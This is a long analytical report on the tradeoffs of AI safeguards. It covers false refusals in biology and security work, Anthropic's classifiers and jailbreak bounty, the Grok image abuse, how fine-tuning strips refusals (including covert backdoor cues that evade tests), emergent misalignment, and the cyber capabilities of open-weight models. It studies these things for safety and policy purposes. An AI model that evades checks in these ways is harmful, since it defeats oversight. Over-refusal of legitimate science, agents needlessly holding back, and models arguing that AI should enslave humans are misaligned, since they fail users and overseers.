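|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.4% | 40,000 | 95 | about 420 |
| Original, higher threshold | 0.05% | 5,000 | 60 | about 83 |
| Improved | 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | about 53 |

The original filter classifies more than 99% of requests correctly, yet over 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Raising its threshold lets through 35,000 more legitimate requests a day but also 35 more malicious ones, a tradeoff the improved filter avoids. Raising the threshold is worthwhile only if a missed malicious request does less harm, on average, than 1,000 false refusals. That may well be true for insults or spam, but it probably isn't for help with a biological weapon.

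The miss rate can also mislead because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. But someone without expertise would need many detailed, correct answers to make a weapon. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

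### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to defend against universal jailbreaks. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then generates thousands of examples of each kind, including disguised and translated ones, to train one classifier for requests and another for answers.

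Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different version than the one that faced the toughest human test.

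*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computing the system needs. A simple detector called a probe checks the model's internal calculations while it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a more accurate classifier, which checks the answer together with the request, making coded language easier to spot. The table compares the versions Anthropic tested during development. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions.

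| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

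The final system uses less compute than the older design, is harder to break and refuses less. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop probably came from changes other than the new design. The security evidence is also more limited than it looks in the table, because the last figure comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. All the researchers worked at Anthropic.

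The refusal rates are averages over everything people ask Claude, including requests about recipes and spreadsheets. If a provider's false refusals all fell on the 1% of requests that concern biology, an average rate of 0.05% would mean that it blocked 5% of those requests. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

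### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI tried to reduce the harm of each refusal by changing how its models handle doubtful requests. Its older models had learned to judge whether the user meant harm, then either answer fully or refuse, so small changes in wording could decide the outcome. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives two questions that ask for the same details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

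For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to give "safe completions", which help as far as the safety policy allows. During training, each answer receives a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the policy, both between 0 and 1. A complete but clearly dangerous answer earns nothing, because *s* is 0. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a safe general explanation scores 0.6, the model learns to prefer the explanation. Because *s* falls gradually with the severity of a violation, the model also learns to avoid the worst mistakes most strongly.

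OpenAI compared two experimental models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

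These results favour partial answers over flat refusals, but the helpfulness scale counts warnings and suggested alternatives as help. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where a polite redirection scores higher than a bare refusal. A model can therefore refuse less often and still leave legitimate work undone. For example, a biologist who needs an exact protocol can't do the experiment with only a general overview.

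### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Researchers measure false refusals with prompts that are safe but resemble dangerous ones. An early set, XSTest, has 250 of these prompts, and current models answer almost all of them. Newer sets use prompts designed to be harder to distinguish from harmful ones. The table gives Jordan's results from August 2026 for the largest model he tested from each company. The figures for Opus 5 include blocks by its input classifier.

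| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |

The models refuse almost no harmless prompts on XSTest but more than a quarter of them on FalseReject. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would be refused, because the test designers chose how suspicious the prompts would look. The tests are more useful for comparing models. On OR-Bench-Hard, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused less than half as often as Opus 5, and Anthropic's classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals.

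Excess caution also affects agents, which carry out actions as well as answering questions. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents can tell when to go ahead with an action and when to hold back. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of those where they should have held back. That balance may be sensible for irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's records, but for routine steps it means someone has to keep restarting the agent.

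### Losses in biology and security

Many legitimate tasks in biology look like dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the microbe it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports, based on interviews, that safeguards often restrict beneficial work with AI agents that use biological tools.

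*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refused protein design requests. It used 47 sets of three prompts, with each set describing the same kind of task for three different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that is a toxin or comes from a more tightly controlled microbe. It also included 15 plainly harmful prompts that any model should refuse. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

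| Model | Human protein | Toxin or tightly controlled microbe | Plainly harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful prompt but only 3% of the prompts about human proteins, so a model can be strict without blocking most ordinary research. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 already refused everything in the two riskiest groups. Mistral Large 3 has the opposite fault of refusing almost nothing. The toxin prompts describe legitimate research, so some refusals in that column are probably mistakes too.

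How much legitimate work safeguards block also depends on the task. The four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein, but 84% of requests to design enzymes. In automated research, one refusal can stop a whole project. If a job has five steps and the model has a 10% chance of refusing each one, the job fails 41% of the time.

*BioFirewall*, which tested models on biosecurity screening, found similar differences between them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless sequences and 82.8% of toxin sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% of the harmless sequences and 76.4% of the toxins. Refusing a toxin isn't clearly a success, because a model that refuses to assess a sequence hasn't screened it.

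When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries, including legitimate ones, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead. According to Silicon Canals, asking Fable 5 what a prion (an infectious protein) is triggered this switch. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

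Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends releasing the model with a broad block on biology, arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed it for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and other users got the model sooner, but the block hampered biologists most. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through much more often, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

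Switching a user to a weaker model does less harm than refusing outright. A student asking how cells divide probably gets nearly as good an answer from the weaker model. A drug developer loses much more, because they may be using Fable 5 only for its greater capability.

Users can make that comparison only if they know about the restriction. Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and decided to make those limits visible, Fortune (2026) reported. The company also warned that false positives would increase while it refined the classifiers. Researchers who see a refusal at least know to try another tool, but those unaware of a limit may trust a poor answer.

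Security researchers face similar blocks. Fable 5 also sent cybersecurity queries to a weaker model at launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) notes that earlier releases had annoyed security researchers for the same reason. OpenAI's general version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber work too. A false refusal can matter a lot when help is urgent, as it was when Hugging Face had trouble analysing its own attack logs.

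### Vetted access for researchers

Providers can reduce these losses by checking who the customer is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security teams. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models that security teams can apply to use this way. If malicious requests are rarer among approved customers, the odds in the base-rate example change, and a provider can reasonably set a higher threshold for blocking these customers' requests.

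Early evidence that less restricted access helps scientists comes mainly from Anthropic. HLTH (2026) reported that the company said in June 2026 that researchers using Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had sped up parts of drug discovery. This suggests approved scientists can do work that the ordinary safeguards would block. It doesn't show how many qualified scientists are still waiting for approval, or how often approved users misuse their access.

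Some researchers can't use trusted-access schemes because they have no institutional account. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a researcher writes that their university can't afford OpenAI accounts and that the restrictions are pushing them towards other AI services. They suggest that OpenAI accept a university email address or identity card instead. The complaint is a single unverified report, but the problem is plausible. The suggested remedy would take little effort, but it would be easier to abuse than requiring an institutional account, since attackers can steal an email account or work at a university.

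Vetting probably stops amateurs more reliably than it stops governments. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and a state weapons programme could apply through a real laboratory with real scientists. A provider therefore still has to monitor approved customers, and may reasonably refuse to give any of them the most dangerous help.

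### Grok and the harm from weak safeguards

In early 2026, Elon Musk's social network X saw great harm because the safeguards on Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, were too weak. Users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people. The flood of requests began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder. Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children.

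Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies some 3 million images in total. The researchers judged that 101 of the sampled images showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error alone.

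According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, the count of 3 million includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, so some may have been harmless or made with consent. But even if only a tenth were abusive, Grok would have produced 300,000 abusive images in eleven days.

X was slow to act. On 3 January it blamed users and threatened to suspend their accounts, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Punishing users afterwards could not undo the harm to people whose pictures had already spread. On 8 January X began allowing only paying users to create images through Grok's account. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in several countries began investigations. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in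 images, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).

The first restriction was poorly targeted because it took image creation on X away from everyone who didn't pay, including people with harmless requests, while paying users could continue the abuse. The second targeted the harmful requests. It may also stop a swimwear shop from editing a photo of its own model, but few people have a good reason to undress someone in a photograph. The EU has since banned using AI to make such images without consent.

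The sexualised images were far more common than weapons requests are, and when misuse is this common, even a crude filter prevents far more harm than it causes. Suppose a filter had caught 95% of the sexualised images but wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, a false refusal rate a hundred times that of Anthropic's newest classifiers. It would have stopped about 2.85 million sexualised images and 80,000 others, or roughly 36 sexualised images for each mistake.

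The restrictions reduced the problem on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half the images in its first sample, from late December, showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share fell below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's separate app and website could still make far more explicit images than Grok on X. Extending the restriction to them would have stopped more abuse while blocking the same few legitimate edits.

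## What fine-tuning access gives and what it puts at risk

A hosted model refuses dangerous requests partly because its developer trained it to. Customers who can fine-tune the model can undo some of that training, deliberately or by accident. The same access lets a law firm or a translator adapt the model to tasks its developer didn't anticipate.

### What training adds to a prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new behaviour persists across conversations without instructions in each prompt. Customers can train on more examples than fit in a single request, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, and they no longer have to send confidential examples with every request.

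A law firm might want a model to find the passages in old cases that matter to a new dispute. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the firm supplies questions and a grader that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. Many rounds of training can teach the model distinctions that lawyers recognise but struggle to write down. The method works only if experts agree on what a good answer is.

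A translation agency that works in a language with few speakers could fine-tune a model on the thousands of sentences it has already translated, far more than would fit in a prompt. Tse and colleagues say the makers of closed models may neglect the needs of small languages and specialised professions, though they give no figures for how much fine-tuning helps.

Fine-tuning can also save money. An insurer that sorts letters into 20 types could have a large model label a few thousand, keep the labels its staff agree with, and train a small, cheap model on them. The prompts would also be shorter, because the trained model wouldn't need instructions and examples with every letter. If those took up 1,500 tokens, an insurer with a million letters a month would save 1.5 billion tokens a month. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends this technique and reports improvements from as few as 50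 to 100 examples.

### How much it still helps

Most published figures for the gains from fine-tuning come from companies that sell it or from their customers. In 2025 early testers of reinforcement fine-tuning claimed a 40% improvement over standard models, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*. That figure means little unless we know what the tasks were, and companies that got poor results had less reason to publicize them.

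Actual use is better evidence that fine-tuning helps someone. Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. That is heavy use, but by few customers for a company of Microsoft's size.

In May 2026, OpenAI told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email and Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, who says that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the maker of Cursor, train models more than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools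 and tests around a model.

OpenAI's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because its customers could fine-tune only older models. One of them complained in a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that the only options were GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, both from April 2025. Customers will sensibly stop fine-tuning if plain GPT-5.5 beats a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but a fine-tuned GPT-5.5 might still beat the plain one. Stronger general models have probably removed much of the need to fine-tune for format or tone. They help less when the task is in a language the model has seen little of, or when the customer wants a small model because a large one costs too much.

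### Who can fine-tune which models

Customers can get this access in several ways, which differ in how much control they have.

| Form of access | How it works | What limits the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's service for a closed model | The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result | The provider's checks, its choice of models and methods, and the date it retires the model |
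| Rented tools for an open-weight model | The customer uploads examples to a cloud company, which supplies the software and chips | The cloud company's rules, though the customer can take the original model elsewhere |
| Possession of the weights | The customer trains the model on any computers available | Hardware, skill, the licence and the law |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026 it has refused jobs from organisations that had never run one, and since July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trains one of these models on the last permitted day will have about eight days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer.

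Microsoft sells OpenAI's models separately and has kept more of them open to fine-tuning than OpenAI has. In May 2026 Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as generally available. That month Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to a wider but still restricted release. Sawers reported, without naming the versions, that business customers could still fine-tune some Gemini models through Google's cloud and some Claude models through Amazon's.

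OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and neither it nor Microsoft listed a newer OpenAI model for fine-tuning. The most capable models that customers can fine-tune in late 2026 are therefore probably open-weight ones such as Kimi K3. Few organisations can afford the hardware to train a model of that size. The open models on Microsoft's list are far smaller, at 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

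### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides example requests with the answers the model should have given. Training looks for a change Δ*θ* to the weights *θ* that minimises

−Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; *θ* + Δ*θ*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired answer *aᵢ*, given the standing instructions *sᵢ* and the user's message *uᵢ*. In other words, training makes the example answers as likely as possible. The formula contains no term for keeping the model's refusals, so they survive only if the change happens to leave them alone.

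Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model more likely to give harmful answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on their own computers. Then they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows how often answers were rated 5 before and after one pass through popular, harmless training sets. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds pictures.

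| Model | Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful makes them less likely to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches weakened safety more, so careless settings matter as well as data. Deliberate attacks weakened it much further. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

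For an honest customer, how much the loss of safeguards matters depends on who uses the fine-tuned model. A model fine-tuned to sort insurance letters never receives a request for malware. Qi and colleagues worry more about a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, which pupils can ask anything, and assumes that the original safeguards still work.

Both models are long obsolete, but later research has found the same weakness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which harmless or hostile fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour. Some of these studies did the fine-tuning through providers' own services. The paper concludes that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

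### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The training data contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. They then asked the fine-tuned model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful, such as recommending dangerous acts or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers.

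In a control experiment, the requests said that the insecure code was for a computer security class, and training on the same code didn't produce the broad misbehaviour. This suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered, so the misbehaving model may have learned something closer to "act against the user" than "write flawed code".

The effect is not universal. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that narrow training had produced surprisingly broad misalignment "in some cases" (*Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*). Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice instead of code, and in models small enough to run on a phone. A customer who trains a health chatbot on unreliable material may therefore get a model that also behaves badly on subjects other than health.

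Research on the causes suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity in similar ways across many topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters grew stronger in the misaligned models. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. Activity recorded before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would later get bad answers.

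Providers could perhaps use such predictions to choose what to test. But Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved, so a provider probably can't avoid the problem just by changing the schedule. The repair is encouraging, but someone has to notice that the model needs it.

### What a provider can check

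Providers can screen training data before they use it. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful examples through three automatic screening tools, and the best one flagged only 27% of the answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the examples, but GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to judge them, so better screening was possible even in 2023. However, none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged another set of examples that contained nothing overtly harmful but still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Screening also can't catch the damage done by ordinary harmless data, because that data contains nothing harmful to flag.

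Screening also requires customers to let the provider inspect their data. Microsoft stops the job, without charging the customer, if it finds too much hateful, violent or self-harm content. A charity training a model to recognise suicidal messages could have trouble passing the screening, since its examples have to contain the content the filter looks for.

OpenAI runs a second check after training. It tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including self-harm, hate, sexual content and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any one category. This can catch accidental damage that inspecting the data would not reveal. But none of the categories is specifically about deceiving users, so a model with emergent misalignment might pass.

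Safety tests can also block harmless work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model trained to plan data analyses had failed the tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. OpenAI changed its system to prevent such failures and advised waiting a day or two before trying again. This failure did little harm, but a customer without an earlier model that had passed would have found it harder to show that the test was wrong.

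A dishonest customer can fine-tune a model to pass safety tests and still follow harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues made a model that scored 4.2% on the standard harmful instructions, close to the original's 1.8%, but 63.3% when they added a hidden cue. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions 99% of the time while escaping data inspection, safety tests and filters on its requests and answers. Tests therefore protect honest customers from accidents much better than they protect the public from a skilled attacker.

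A provider can look for damage and also try to repair it by mixing examples of proper refusals into the customer's data. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst rating in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

| Customer's data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with refusals mixed in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 refusals) |
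| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 refusals) |

The refusals removed about three-quarters of the damage from the harmful data but less than half of the damage from Alpaca, and 1,000 refusals worked no better than 500. Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether adding the refusals made the model worse at the customer's task. If adding them did, hospitals and security companies would probably suffer most, since some of their legitimate questions resemble those the model is learning to refuse.

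Providers can avoid the problem of judging data and models by vetting customers instead. Microsoft's restricted release of GPT-5 fine-tuning would allow this, but there is little public evidence on how much vetting reduces misuse. Vetting also shuts out some honest applicants, as it does when used to control access to biology and security models.

Finally, a provider can limit fine-tuning to models that would do limited harm even without refusals. This is the only protection that doesn't depend on catching an attacker, and it has little effect on anyone who wants a small model for a routine task. But it excludes drug developers and security teams that need specialised training on a frontier model. OpenAI's customers already face such a limit, though the company says it closed its fine-tuning service because of falling demand, not safety.

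### Between a prompt and a download

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argued in a policy brief on Qi and colleagues' research that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The risks are still not equal, because the provider can monitor and withdraw a fine-tuned model, and every attacker has to get past the provider's checks.

Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a workable middle course for models that would not be very dangerous without their refusals. Data screening, tests and added refusals can prevent many accidents with these models, and the provider can deal with the remaining abuse as it appears. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, closing that person's account may be too late. The provider should assume that a determined customer can defeat the checks, and offer fine-tuning of such a model only to organisations it would trust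 with an unrestricted version.

Even a well-run fine-tuning service can't replace published weights for every customer. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to a provider can't upload them as training data, and nobody can keep a hosted model after the provider retires it. Some customers will rewrite their prompts when OpenAI's service closes. Those who still need fine-tuning may move to open-weight models. They can keep the models they build that way, but no provider has to test them before anyone uses them.

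## How much danger published weights add

Most customers who move from a hosted service to an open-weight model want it for ordinary work. Attackers can download the same model, and no provider can see what either group does with it. How much danger the download adds depends on what attackers could do without it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models will add beyond closed ones, but there is now some evidence on computer security and a little on biology.

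### Comparing the world with and without a release

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an evaluator names a specific harm and a specific kind of attacker, works out what that attacker can already do, and measures what the new weights change. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a harm, because a model that writes convincing scam emails may be useless against a well-defended bank. The attacker must be specific too, because a model that would greatly help a lone criminal may add nothing to what a government hacking unit can already do.

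The extra harm per year is roughly

Δ*H* = *D* × (*n₁p₁* − *n₀p₀*),

where *D* is the damage from one successful attack, *n* is the number of attempts a year and *p* is the chance that each succeeds. The subscript 0 stands for the world without the release and 1 for the world with it. In an invented example, criminals make 200 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks. A new open model raises the success rate to 6%. Because it is cheap and never refuses, it also tempts people into 100 more attempts. There are now 18 successful attacks, so the harm has risen by 80% although the success rate rose by only one percentage point.

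Most published tests measure something close to *p* and provide little information about *n*, which depends partly on price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the prices of running different models on a long simulated attack. At the developers' advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Someone looking for any poorly defended company, rather than a particular one, can afford that many failures.

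Published weights can also cause harm indirectly. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which is harder to do through a monitored service. A test of the open model's own skills would not detect this risk.

The comparison can also show that a release is nearly harmless. Tse and colleagues point out that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

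### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models shows roughly how long after a closed model's release anyone can run an equally good one without the provider's safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

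Epoch AI's standard for catching up is lenient. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the index leaves out closed models that companies have not released. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so its figures don't show the gap narrowing.

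AISI did find a narrowing gap in computer security. The open models it tested in 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, but by July 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. It also ran models through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

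CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 separately and got similar results. The table also includes a visual reasoning test from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
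| AISI | Short computer security tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's computer security skills | About 4 months |

All these figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched, not how long open models will take to match the current leaders. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also warns against applying its figures to abilities outside computer security. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes attacks look easier than they are. But AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

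### What Kimi K3 added

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, days before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results, which allow a fairly concrete comparison. Suppose the harm is a break-in at a small company with weak defences, by a criminal who already has a way into its network but lacks the skill to go further.

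Before July, this criminal could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Its release therefore made this attacker more capable, though one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The leading US models were far ahead, averaging 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs. The difference was even larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading models gained full control of the target program in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

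These comparisons measure the models' abilities, which is different from what a criminal can get out of them. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, but an ordinary customer would face them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore be the most useful model available to someone who can't get past a US provider's safeguards, even though it is much less capable. Someone with a reliable jailbreak would gain little from it beyond privacy and a lower price.

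Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one suite of long attacks. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set but had no verified successes. Two independent evaluations therefore place Kimi K3 between the older open models and the leading closed models.

Later versions of the model may be more dangerous than the one released. The model's licence allows anyone to modify it, according to TechInformed, so someone could train it further for attacks. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and use files. Improving that software can make a published model more dangerous long after it was tested.

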